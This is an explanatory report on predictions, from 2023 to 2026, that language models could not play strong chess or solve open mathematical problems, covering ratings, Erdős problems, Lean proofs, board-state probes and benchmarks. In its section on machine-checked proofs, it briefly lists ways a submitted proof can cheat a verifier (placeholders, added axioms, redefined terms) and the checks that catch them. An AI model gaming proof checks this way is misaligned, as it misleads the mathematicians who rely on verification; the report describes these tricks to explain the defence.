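# Predictions that language models would never play strong chess or solve open mathematical problems

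## What was predicted, and what is needed to judge it

From 2023 on, some researchers, mathematicians and commentators said that language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could not play good chess or solve open problems in mathematics. Some meant only the models of the day, while others named a year or said that no language model ever would. By December 2026, AI systems had solved several famous open problems, but the best general-purpose models still played chess at about the level of a strong club player or expert, far below the leading grandmasters.

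A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token; a program picks one, appends it and runs the network again. Companies then train the network further to follow instructions. A reasoning model is a language model trained further still, usually with rewards for correct answers, to write out its working at length before it answers. It still produces one token at a time, but the working can include a failed attempt, a correction and a fresh start. OpenAI's o1, the first widely used reasoning model, came out in September 2024, so anyone writing in 2023 was looking at models without this extra training.

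### Why next-word prediction looked like the wrong tool

A language model plays chess by continuing the text of a game record. Records on the internet list the players, their ratings and the moves in standard notation, and a model trained on enough of them can continue a new one. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini described the procedure in 2023. The user gives the model the header of a game between Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, followed by White's first move, "e4", and the model outputs "e5", the standard reply. The user then adds White's next move and repeats the process until the game ends. Carlini found that the model played remarkably well even in positions that had never occurred online. But the procedure doesn't select for winning moves. The model outputs the move that such a record would probably contain, which is a weak move if the record is of two weak players.

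Conventional chess programs look ahead through possible moves. In a simplified count by the writer Cory Massaro in *LLMs Can't Teach You Shit*, 20 options at every turn produce 20^10 sequences over ten turns, or about ten trillion. A program that keeps only the three most promising moves each turn has 3^10 = 59,049 to examine. After ChatGPT lost to a 1979 Atari chess game, the engineer Chris Hay said in IBM's *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess* that "chess is a search problem", whereas a language model predicts tokens.

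The doubts about mathematics concerned meaning and novelty. In *How Will the New AI Impact Mathematics Research?*, the mathematician Keith Devlin described mathematical concepts as towers of abstraction founded on the physical and social world. He argued that people attach meanings to the symbols at the top because they climbed the towers as students, while language models handle only the symbols. *Mathematics and Machine Creativity* (2024), a survey, focused on novelty, arguing that models recombine patterns learned from their training data, whereas a breakthrough such as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem required leaving an established method behind. Such doubts were common enough that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, recalled in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) that a year earlier there had been a suspicion of "some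 fundamental obstruction".

Predictions like these are older than language models. In 1989 Kasparov, then world chess champion, told the French magazine *Jeux & Stratégie*, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" *Kasparov Interviews*, by the chess historian Edward Winter, reproduces the remark and gives its issue and page. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½. Friedel (2026), who was on Kasparov's team, recalls the loss in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*.

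People rely too much on past failed predictions about AI. Boston Review describes, with evident scepticism, a syllogism that circulates among mathematicians: people said AI could never solve Go, AlphaZero solved Go, mathematics is also a game, therefore AI will solve mathematics. Kasparov's mistake about chess programs is at most weak evidence that Devlin was mistaken about language models, which are different machines used for a different task.

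### Four kinds of statement

Much of the disagreement over who was right comes from confusing four claims that take different evidence to refute: that models cannot do something now, that they never will be able to, that they will not do it before a given date, and that they will not do it without some new ingredient.

In February 2026 Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* described AI as "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". This is a claim about the present, so only facts about February 2026 can refute it, such as a major problem that a model had already solved or could have solved at the time. In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős. The announcement did not show that the claim was false when published, although "nowhere near" suggests a wait longer than three months.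 Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, was more guarded in The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), saying only that he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing "a genuinely new idea". Refuting that would require evidence that he had already seen such an example.

A single counterexample, at any date, refutes a prediction that something will never happen, provided the prediction is specific. Devlin argued that there are problems which humans can solve and AI cannot, and gave one specific, possible example, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. An AI proof of the hypothesis rules out that example, and one now exists. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on it. That November,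 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the proof-checking software, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Devlin's general claim is much harder to refute because it doesn't name a problem, so a defender can always move on to the next unsolved one. Devlin conceded a matching difficulty on the other side, that nobody can prove a universal negative. Massaro's prediction that language models "will probably never win" at chess leaves room for an exception, and the companion claim that they are unlikely to become more than "mediocre" players can't be tested until someone attaches a rating to "mediocre".

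Dated forecasts are the easiest to settle. The prediction-market site Manifold, where people trade on the outcomes of questions, has a market on whether a language model will beat a super grandmaster, a player with a classical rating above 2700, by the end of 2028. Manifold's *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess* stood at 43% in February 2026, and Accrue's *Manifold Creator* page showed it at 42% in June. Adam Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gave 80% for nearly the same event. A qualifying win before 2029 would refute anyone who had said flatly that it would not happen. It would not refute the traders at 42%, though their forecast would score worse than Khoja's. Judging probabilities takes a run of forecasts. The mathematician Daniel Litt has staked money on a dated claim about AI-written mathematics.

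Hay's prediction about search is conditional, because he ruled out good chess only from next-token prediction alone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's argument that the models lack a dependable internal model of the board has the same form. A system that succeeds without the missing ingredient refutes such a claim. One that succeeds after acquiring it supports the claim, as when a language model wins by calling a chess engine. A reasoning model that writes down several candidate moves, follows each for a few turns and picks one is harder to judge. If that is search, the model has met Hay's condition, but if it is only more next-token prediction, a strong result would count against him. Hay would need to have said beforehand which it is. Massaro does discuss reasoning models, but falls back on the claim that teaching a language model a known procedure will always be less efficient than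 programming the procedure directly. A model that reached grandmaster strength very inefficiently would not refute that claim.

Many statements don't make clear whether they are about current systems or the whole approach. Abram Demski, for example, reports the AI researcher Cole Wyeth's view that language models "are not capable of performing novel research". In early 2025, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *OK Google, Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that he had seen no evidence of AI doing research-level mathematics autonomously. He was slightly sceptical that it would work "beyond some point", but didn't say where that point was. He was more exact with Live Science, saying that a computer had not yet produced a proof of a theorem that no human can prove. In August 2026, Bruce Schneier wrote in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* that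 true novelty was still largely out of reach but that the distinction might not last long, which makes clear that he was describing current systems.

### Chess strength in numbers

"Good chess" means little without a rating. Chess organisations rate players with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, in which the difference between two ratings gives an expected score. For player A with rating Ra against player B with rating Rb,

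E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Take A at 2000 and B at 1600. The exponent is −400/400 = −1, so E = 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. This is a score and not a chance of winning: 82 wins and 18 draws in a hundred games would produce it, and so would 91 wins and nine losses. B's expected score is the remaining 0.09.

After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K is a constant, commonly 20 for established players. A, who is expected to win, gains about 1.8 points for a win and drops about 18.2 for a loss.

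The levels below are approximate. The right-hand column comes from the formula and gives the expected score of a player at that rating against an opponent rated 2700.

| Level | Rating | Expected score against 2700 |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 800 | below 0.0001 |
| Ordinary club player | 1500 | 0.001 |
| Strong club player | 1900 | 0.01 |
| Expert | 2100 | 0.03 |
| FIDE master | 2300 | 0.09 |
| International master | 2400 | 0.15 |
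| Grandmaster | 2500 | 0.24 |
| Super grandmaster | 2700 | 0.50 |

An expert should score about three points in a hundred games against a super grandmaster, most likely from a handful of draws. One unusually good result would not show that an expert, or a language model, plays at grandmaster strength.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 300 points to every player's rating in a pool would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a rating of 2000 has meaning only relative to the opponents against whom it was earned. FIDE, the international chess federation, rates in-person games between tournament players. Lichess and Chess.com rate online games, mostly fast ones, among much larger groups of casual players, and both use variants of a different system called Glicko. Newcomers to Lichess start at 1500, while Chess.com lets them pick a starting level. Amateurs commonly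 have a Lichess rating a few hundred points above their FIDE rating, but the gap varies with strength and speed of play, so subtracting a fixed number does not reliably convert one to the other.

Chess engines are rated mostly on games against other engines, so their ratings should not be expected to match the human scale. Friedel puts the best engines at about 3600, and by the Elo formula a 2800 player should score one point in a hundred games against them. But in a reply to a reader, he passes on an expert's guess that a world champion with unlimited time could hope for one draw in ten games, which is five times that score.

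### Open problems and machine-checked proofs

An open problem is a mathematical question with no known answer in the literature. A question can look open even if its answer was published and then forgotten. On Christmas morning 2025, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced that a language model had solved Problem 333 of the Erdős collection. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

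Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions and offered cash prizes for many of them, from $10 to thousands of dollars. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting the questions at erdosproblems.com, and by August 2026 the site listed 565 as solved and 652 as open. In this report, an "Erdős problem" is a question listed on that site.

The best known is probably the unit distance problem, which is to place N points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Devlin's *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem* gives the example of nine points, which form 8 such pairs in a straight line and 12 in a 3 × 3 grid. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that for large N the maximum number of pairs grows barely faster than N, that is, no faster than N^(1+ε) for any ε above zero. Most mathematicians who worked on the problem assumed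 he was right and tried to prove the conjecture, but OpenAI's model disproved it.

Few other problems in the catalogue have that standing. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) say in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the site revived them, and that straightforward modifications of well-known techniques were enough to solve them. The unit distance problem and two others they name, numbers 146 and 183, were famous in their fields and had been the subject of numerous papers. To separate hard problems from neglected ones, Bloom picked 68 open problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. With a budget of $300 a problem, GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of them and four other models resolved none. "AI solved an Erdős problem" can therefore refer to a routine solution of a neglected problem or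 to a result that specialists had sought for decades, so a claim about open problems needs to specify which kind is meant.

Many of the recent solutions come with a proof in Lean, a formal language for writing theorems and their proofs as code. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and from results already established. It therefore rejects fluent but mistaken arguments, the usual failing of language models.

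The check must also guard against cheating. Code can leave a gap with a placeholder, add the desired result as an axiom, or redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore use a tool called Comparator, which compares the submitted statement and its definitions with a trusted copy, permits only Lean's three standard axioms, and reruns the whole proof through the kernel. Readers must still trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment in which it runs.

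People must also check that the formal statement matches the original question, because a proof can be correct even when the two differ. Part of Problem 741, for example, concerns the "density" of a set of numbers, a term with several technical meanings. An AI agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another. It remains open under a third, though the site marks the problem as solved.

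Lean is also limited in scope. A model may have a correct argument but fail to formalise it because Lean's library lacks the background theory. Castelvecchi reported that, as late as May 2026, only a limited range of mathematics could be formalised in Lean. Acceptance by the kernel also does not show whether the idea was new or how much of it came from a person, and it may not help anyone understand the theorem. According to Physics World, the mathematician David Bessis argues that people cannot always read the proofs that Lean can verify, and that mathematicians then lose much of what they wanted from a proof.

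## Why language models were said to be unable to play chess well

Most of the well-known arguments that language models can't play chess well date from the summer of 2025, when reasoning models were less than a year old. Critics said that the models copied openings without understanding them, kept no record of where the pieces stood, couldn't search through possible moves, and learned the game in the wrong way. These arguments overlap, since a player who has lost track of the board can't search either, but the evidence on each is different.

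### Memorised openings

In June 2025, Marcus pointed out in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that thousands of web pages give the standard replies to 1. e4, so a model can produce several respectable opening moves just by repeating the most common ones. By the middlegame there are billions of possible positions, and memorized games cover only a few of them. Marcus wrote that models then play worse and make illegal moves.

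The programmer Yossi Kreinin (2025) described a test of the same idea in *LLMs aren't world models*. Kreinin played weak moves, reasoning that a model would have seen the strong ones a million times. The model replied sensibly, with cheerful commentary, until about move 10, when it tried to move a knight that wasn't there. In a second attempt in August 2025, the model lost track of the board by move 9. However, a stronger player, rated 2100 on Lichess, reported in *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess* that OpenAI's o4-mini played "monstrously well" for 15 moves and had the better position when it began to hallucinate.

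It is unclear from these games whether the models made mistakes because the positions were unfamiliar or because the games had grown long. By move 15 the position is usually new, but the model also has a longer record of moves to follow, and a mistake in following it would look the same as one caused by an unfamiliar position.

If a model keeps playing well after a game has diverged from everything in its training data, copying cannot explain its play. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) reported this of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues text rather than chatting, and found no invalid move in at least a few thousand. But Carlini had no access to OpenAI's training data. Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, trained a small network on millions of chess games, so he could compare its games with the training data. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World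 Representation* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that all of 100 sampled games had diverged from that data by the tenth turn, which is unsurprising because there are about 119 million ways to play the first three moves on each side. Yet 99.8% of the network's moves were legal, and it could still find a legal move 80 turns into a game.

To rule out copying, the research organisation Epoch AI generated the positions in *Chess Puzzles* (2025) by program, and none of them appears in any other source. Each has a single best move according to Stockfish, a leading chess engine. A model that does well on these puzzles can't be recalling the answers, so memorisation explains good openings but not all of the play that follows.

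### Illegal moves and the missing board

Marcus's main claim was that language models don't keep track of the current position. A conventional chess program stores the position explicitly, as a table of which piece stands on which square, and updates the table after every move. Marcus calls such a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation a world model, and he inferred from language models' illegal moves that they don't form one. In a game that a reader sent in, ChatGPT moved a queen through a knight, although it had correctly told Marcus that a queen can't do this. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist in France, found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 made illegal moves after as few as four moves. Marcus added in *GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, published in August, that Acher had found GPT-5 still struggling with the rules.

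That same summer, ChatGPT's loss to a 1970s console became the popular illustration of the problem. According to Time Extension's *ChatGPT Lost A Chess Game Against The 48-Year-Old Atari 2600* (2025), Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, set ChatGPT's GPT-4o model against the easiest level of Video Chess, a 1979 cartridge for the Atari 2600. ChatGPT mistook rooks for bishops, missed pawn forks (a pawn attacking two pieces at once) and repeatedly lost track of the pieces. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT got absolutely wrecked by Atari 2600 in beginner's chess match*, the Atari program looked only one or two moves ahead. Caruso changed the Atari's piece icons after ChatGPT's replies blamed them for its errors, but it still lost. In The Decoder's *ChatGPT lost badly to Atari's 1979 Video Chess engine*, Caruso called its failure to retain the board from one turn to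 the next "very disappointing".

The Atari game is weak evidence. Caruso did not record it, according to We Are The Mighty's *An Atari 2600 console ‘absolutely wrecked’ an AI model*, so the details come from one person's account. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model. It also seems to have had to interpret the Atari's graphics, so some of the confusion between rooks and bishops may have come from misreading the images.

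Anthropic's chatbot Claude wrote the most sweeping statement of the case. A blogger at York University in Toronto posted Claude's summary on 28 July 2026 in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026). The blogger reports that Claude first disputed the claim that language models fall short of a competent human at chess, and agreed only after repeated pushback. The longer document, *ChessBench* (2026), argues that frontier models play badly because they don't maintain an adequate model of the board. It includes no new experiments and takes its figures from the site chessbench.ai, so it is better read as a statement of the position than as independent support for it.

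Even if the document's figures are accurate, they support less than it claims. The site's "coherence" score multiplies the share of moves that were legal by the share of games with no illegal move. GPT-5.4 has the highest score, 0.915, and since neither factor can exceed 1, at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. The document attributes this 8.5% to "the best model", but the strongest player in its table is Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose coherence of 0.810 means that up to 19% of its games could have contained an illegal move.

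Even so, such rates can result from rare illegal moves. If a model makes 40 moves a game and each is legal with the same probability p, the coherence score is p × p^40. A score of 0.915 then gives p ≈ 0.998, or about one illegal move in 460. A model with no information about where the pieces stood would be very unlikely to make so few illegal moves.

*ChessBench* treats one experiment as decisive. In it, giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. But with the list, a model can pick a legal move without tracking the board, and more than a quarter of Claude Opus's moves were still illegal. Something other than board tracking, perhaps the answer format, must have caused those failures, and it may also have caused many of the failures without the list. *ChessBench* acknowledges that the experiment doesn't prove that the model lacks a lasting board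 representation.

An illegal move does not always mean that the model has forgotten the position. One of o3's illegal moves in Acher's tests was a capture with a pinned pawn, a pawn shielding its own king from attack. A player can know where every piece stands and still overlook the pin. A commenter on *Large language models learn to represent the world*, an online discussion of a network trained on the board game Othello, suggested that a model might have learned chess completely and still make random errors at some rate that cannot be reduced to zero. In a YouTube tournament between chatbots, Massaro noticed that when a bot added a piece that should not have been there, the piece had usually stood on that square earlier in the game. This looks more like a failure to update a representation of the board than the lack of one.

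Acher had seen "no apparent progress" in the chess of general reasoning models. *LLM Chess* (2025), which ranked more than 50 models on their results and the legality of their moves, suggests otherwise. According to the project's notes, models from 2024 often made illegal moves or failed to keep up the dialogue. By 2025, reasoning models such as o3 did so well against an opponent playing random moves that *LLM Chess* had to add a chess engine as an opponent.

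### Reading the board from inside a network

Illegal moves are indirect evidence about what a network represents. Kenneth Li and colleagues used a more direct method with Othello, a game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. They trained a small language model on records of randomly generated games without giving it the rules. The model learned to make legal moves, and a classifier could recover the position from its internal activity. *Large language models learn to represent the world* explains that when the researchers altered that activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in that position.

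Marcus called this the only solid result of its kind and wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had systematically derived a world model "anywhere else, not in more complicated games". Karvonen had published such a result for chess seventeen months earlier, in January 2024.

Karvonen's networks had 25 or 50 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models. They learned to predict the next character in game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" and never received the rules or the position. To look for a representation of the board inside the networks, Karvonen used a simple classifier called a board-state probe.

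1. Give the network a game record and stop when it is about to predict the next move. At any one layer, its activity is a list of 512 numbers, A.
2. Choose a square. It has 13 possible states, because it is either empty or holds one of six kinds of piece belonging to one of two players.
3. Multiply A by a 512 × 13 table of weights, W. This produces 13 scores, one for each state. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: the probability of state i is e^(score i) divided by the sum of e^(score j) over all 13 states.
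4. Adjust W, using 10,000 games whose positions are known, until the correct states receive high probabilities. The network itself doesn't change.
5. Do the same for the other 63 squares, each with its own W, and test the finished probes on another 10,000 games.

The probe has to be simple, because a more powerful classifier might work out the position itself. A weighted sum can't work out a chess position from a list of moves, so if it gets the position right from the network's activations, the network must already have done most of the computation.

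In January 2024 the best probe classified 99.2% of squares correctly. That March, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reported 99.6%. Probes on networks with random weights reached about 75%, presumably because many squares are empty or still hold their original piece. Accuracy per square also makes the result look slightly better than it is. With 64 squares, 99.6% accuracy means about one wrong square in every four positions, and 99.2% means about one in every two.

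The probes worked best when they sorted the pieces into "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the side to move. A version that sorted them into white and black was only 86% accurate. Karvonen guesses that the network learns one procedure for choosing a move and uses it for both players.

A network may contain information that it never uses, so Karvonen also edited the board. He found a piece that the network was about to move, took the direction p that the probe associated with that piece on that square, and subtracted it from the activity x:

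x′ = x − αp

where α sets the strength of the change. The game record stayed the same. A network that relied on its internal board should now play as if the piece had vanished. Without the edit, only about 41% of the moves were legal on a board lacking the piece, mostly because the network went on moving it. With the edit, the larger network's figure rose to 92%. Karvonen tested 5,000 positions and sampled five moves in each. The edit also made some other pieces less distinct, which may account for part of the remaining 8%.

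Marcus's statement that only Othello had yielded a board model was therefore wrong when he made it. The pattern in the chess network tracks the position as the game proceeds, and the network's moves depend on it. Marcus could reply that a pattern spread across 512 numbers isn't the explicit structure he wants, something like a database that a programmer can point to. The result also counts against Kreinin, who argued that knowing where the pieces are would help a model predict moves "very marginally, if at all". Karvonen's networks learned the position because they had to predict moves. Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (2025) proposed an algorithm for how such a network computes the position.

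### Why a chatbot may still lose the board

The probes do not show that ChatGPT, or any other general chatbot, keeps an accurate internal record of the board. Karvonen's networks were trained only on chess, had a vocabulary of 32 characters, and always received the game in the format of their training data. Developers train a chatbot on a vast mixture of text and then train it to hold conversations.

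The chat format seems to matter a lot. In *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (November 2024), Willison described the blogger Dynomight's finding that most language models were terrible at chess, while the older gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was good. Dynomight's main explanation was that models play much worse when the game is presented as a chat instead of a record to be continued. A lack of chess games in the training data is a less likely cause, at least for GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on a collection of games by players rated above 1800.

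A probe requires access to a network's internal activity, which companies rarely give to outsiders. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that needs only the model's output. It compares the legal moves in the position a model predicts with those in the true position, so an error counts for more when it changes what the players can do. On this measure, models had trouble keeping a coherent position over long sequences. Outside chess, *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn’t Have a Coherent Understanding* (Communications of the ACM, November 2024) reported that even the best language models don't form a true model of the world and its rules, and so can fail unexpectedly on similar tasks.

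The chatbots of 2025 often lost track of the position, as Marcus said, but he was wrong to treat this as a general property of networks that learn by predicting text.

### Writing as a form of search

Hay objected that a model that only predicts tokens can't search. Strong players and modern engines keep the search manageable by pruning, or discarding bad moves early. The Atari program couldn't prune, so it tried every move but looked only a move or two ahead. According to the IBM article, generative AI can neither prune nor try every move.

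The objection that language models can't look ahead has some merit when a model answers immediately, because a network has a fixed number of layers and can do only a fixed amount of computation before it produces a token. Karvonen's 16-layer network didn't represent the board accurately until layer 12, which left four layers for choosing the move. Carlini argues that a model must still look at least one move ahead to play legally, since a move is illegal if it lets the opponent capture the king. Karvonen thought it plausible that his network carried out a small internal search, but didn't test for one. Strong play doesn't always need explicit search, as a network trained only on chess has reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating on Lichess without it.

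A reasoning model has another way round the limit. Whatever it writes becomes part of its input, so the text serves as working memory, and a longer text allows more work. Suppose White is choosing between two moves, with a pawn worth 1 and a bishop worth 3. White's bishop can take a pawn. If Black then plays a quiet reply, White is a pawn ahead, but Black can instead trap the bishop, which leaves White at 1 − 3 = −2. The alternative is a rook move that keeps material level whatever Black does. White should assume the best reply, so each move is worth the lowest of the outcomes that can follow it:

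- bishop takes pawn: min(+1, −2) = −2
- rook move: min(0, 0) = 0

White therefore moves the rook. A chess engine carries out this procedure, known as minimax, in memory for millions of positions. A reasoning model can do it in prose, without a separate search program. It writes down the capture, finds the reply that traps the bishop, rejects the line and tries the rook move.

Searching in prose is very slow, however. Suppose a model uses ten tokens on each position and writes 20,000 tokens of working, which covers 2,000 positions. With three candidate moves at every turn, looking six single moves ahead takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,092 positions, and a seventh would bring the total to 3,279. So the model can look about three moves ahead for each side, if it wastes no tokens. It must also track the position correctly in every line it considers. Otherwise it may reject a good move because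 of a reply that is actually illegal. Written reasoning therefore answers the objection that language models can't search at all, but it makes them depend even more on tracking the position.

Hay didn't think the limitation was permanent. He told IBM that if ChatGPT were allowed to write code and had a notepad to keep track of the game, "I bet it could probably win."

### Learning by imitation

Massaro's prediction is based on how language models learn. Human beginners start with principles that a teacher puts into words, and with experience they develop a feeling for good and bad moves that they can't fully explain. In Massaro's view, a language model stays at the verbal stage and learns to tell stories about attack and defence, while a real chess program calculates and prunes.

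But a language model can learn chess without commentary. Karvonen trained his networks only on the moves of games. They reached modest ratings, one about 1300 in a day of training and another 1500 after a few more days.

A more serious problem is that the model predicts likely moves rather than good ones. When Carlini started a game with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings the king out on move two, the model brought out Black's king as well. This is a terrible reply but a likely one, because people who play the Bongcloud are usually not being serious. Carlini also found that the model solved only about half as many chess puzzles when the same positions were reached through absurd moves. He suggested that the model might have inferred that the players were weak and imitated them, or that the strange moves might have corrupted its internal representation of the board.

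Karvonen's March paper helps to choose between these. A second probe classified the players in a game as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network, so the trained network was estimating how strong the players were. He then had it play from positions reached by 20 random moves. Its score against the weakest level of Stockfish dropped from 69.6% to 16.7%, and the probe classified 99.4% of a sample of such games as low-skill. Adding a "high skill" direction to the network's activity raised the score to 43.2%.

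Since that direction contained no information about the position, the network must have lost much of its strength by imitating weak players. In ordinary games, the same change raised the score only slightly, to 72.3%. Imitation can therefore hide some of a network's ability, but uncovering it won't raise a network from club level to grandmaster level.

Developers reward reasoning models for correct answers during training, which gives the models a goal other than imitation, but they have had little reason to do this for chess. Kreinin remarks that nobody uses language models as chess engines, so they have learned the game only "by accident". He allows that they might fail at it for silly reasons that would be easy to fix. If so, their weak play in 2025 reflected companies' training choices more than a limit on what the models could learn.

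### Which statements were predictions

Much of this writing made no predictions about chess. In August 2025, The Spectator's *LLM chess*, a column on a tournament between leading chatbots, called their play woeful "for the time being", which left open whether they would improve.

| Source | Date | Statement about chess | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massaro | undated | Language models will probably never win and are unlikely to become more than mediocre | Prediction with no end date |
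| Marcus | June 2025 | They never form a proper model of the board | Description of existing models in general terms |
| Hay, in IBM | July 2025 | Next-token prediction doesn't suit chess, but a model with the right tools could probably win | Conditional prediction of success |
| Kreinin | August 2025 | A model lost the board by move 9 | Description |
| The Spectator | August 2025 | The play is woeful for now | Description |
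| *ChessBench* | July 2026 | Frontier models can't reliably track the board, and the cause is architectural | Description with a general diagnosis |

Of these writers, only Massaro predicted that language models would stay weak at chess. Marcus was not making a forecast when he wrote that ChatGPT "never induces" a proper model of the board. He used the present tense and gave no date or rating that later models would fail to reach. Kreinin used chess as evidence for other predictions, that language models would never handle large code bases autonomously and would never reliably know what they don't know. He said that he meant "never" in the sense in which y = ax + b will never represent a parabola.

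## How chess strength is measured, and the results from 2023 to 2026

Massaro expected language models to remain mediocre at chess. Testing that prediction requires ratings, but the same model can get very different ratings in different tests. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was rated 758 in one test, 1334 in another and 1686 in a third. The tests use different rating scales, and they also differ in what they show the model and how they treat its mistakes. On a single scale, a player rated 1686 would score about 99.5% against a player rated 758.

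### How the model sees the game

In all of these tests, a program keeps track of the actual position. It sends the model a description of the game, reads a move from the reply, updates the position and gets the opponent's move.

The simplest way to describe a position is the move list that Carlini used, which leaves the model to work out where the pieces stand. Small details of the text can matter. In one game, the opponent castled kingside, written "O-O", and the model continued the text with "-O", which changed the opponent's move to "O-O-O", or castling queenside. Dynomight found that some open models played much worse if the record ended with a space.

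Most later tests show the board too, either as a diagram made of text characters or in a one-line code called FEN. The starting position in FEN is:

`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`

Lowercase letters stand for Black's pieces, capitals for White's, and an 8 for eight empty squares. The rest records whose turn it is, which castling moves remain possible and a few other facts the rules depend on.

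*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of describing the same 1,000 positions, without listing the legal moves. o3 chose a legal move 98.0% of the time when given the position in FEN, and 86.9% of the time when it had to reconstruct the position from a long conversation of moves. For DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, the rate dropped from 82.5% to 44.6%.

*LLM Chess* uses a dialogue instead. On each turn the model must pick one of three commands: display the board, list the legal moves or make a move. It isn't shown any earlier moves. *LLM Chess* tested several versions of this setup on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, in sets of 30 games against an opponent that moves at random. In the standard dialogue o4-mini scored 22 points. It scored 29 when the prompt already included the board and the legal moves, so that it only had to choose a move.

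The Elo formula converts these scores into rating differences. A player who scores a fraction s is ahead by 400 × log₁₀(s/(1 − s)) points, which gives 176 points for 22 out of 30 and 585 for 29 out of 30. Thirty games give only a rough estimate, but the change is about 400 points, the gap between a strong club player and a FIDE master.

A list of legal moves helps some models far more than others. When the board was given in FEN notation, removing the list cut the score of xAI's Grok 3 Mini from 63% to 37% against an opponent that moved at random, but cut o4-mini's only from 95% to 87%. In the games that Liu and colleagues ran, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated 1819 with the list and 1616 without it.

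### What happens after a mistake

The rule for illegal moves can decide a model's results. Suppose 98% of a model's moves are legal and it makes 40 moves a game. If the first illegal move loses, the model completes a game with probability 0.98^40 ≈ 0.45, so it forfeits about 55% of its games. If it gets one retry per move, also legal 98% of the time, it fails twice in a row on 0.02² = 0.0004 of its moves and forfeits about 1.6% of its games. The real forfeit rate with a retry is probably higher, because a model that has misread the position may repeat its mistake.

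Tests have quite different rules for models that fail to give a legal move. One public leaderboard, which rates language models on the scale of Lichess's slow "classical" games, allows one retry and then counts the game as a loss. *LLM Chess* allows three attempts at each step of the dialogue and ten steps per move. Dynomight gave OpenAI's models ten tries and, if all ten failed, played a random legal move for them, which keeps the game going but can introduce a blunder that the model didn't make.

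Models also lose for reasons that have little to do with chess. Against the random mover in *LLM Chess*, models without reasoning training lost 72% of games by failing to follow the instructions and only 3% by checkmate. OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes gave no answer within ten minutes. The project excluded such games from its results when the opponent was the random mover but counted them as losses when it was a chess engine. In Epoch AI's puzzle test, auditors found that several versions of Claude often used up their token allowance without submitting a move. Since October 2026, the program has prompted such a model to continue or, if the whole budget is gone, to answer at once.

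### Turning results into a rating

A chess rating measures strength only relative to other players in the same pool, so comparing models with people requires anchors, which are opponents whose ratings stay fixed. *LLM Chess* uses the engine Dragon 1, whose weakest level corresponds to about 250 on Chess.com. Each higher level adds 125 points. The Lichess-scale leaderboard has four anchors: a program that plays random moves (400), Maia-1100 (1628), Maia-1900 (1816), and the engine Eubos (2357). The Maia programs are neural networks trained to play like people of a given strength.

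With fixed opponents, the best estimate of a model's rating R is the value at which its expected points add up to the points it actually scored:

Σ (S − E(R)) = 0

where S is the result of a game and E(R) is the expected score from the Elo formula. For o3 at low reasoning effort, the results published in *LLM Chess* give R ≈ 723.

| Dragon level | Engine's rating | Games | o3's points | Expected points if R = 723 |
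|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 33 | 27 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 375 | 33 | 24 | 29.1 |
| 3 | 500 | 33 | 25 | 25.8 |
| 4 | 625 | 33 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| 5 | 750 | 32 | 23 | 14.8 |
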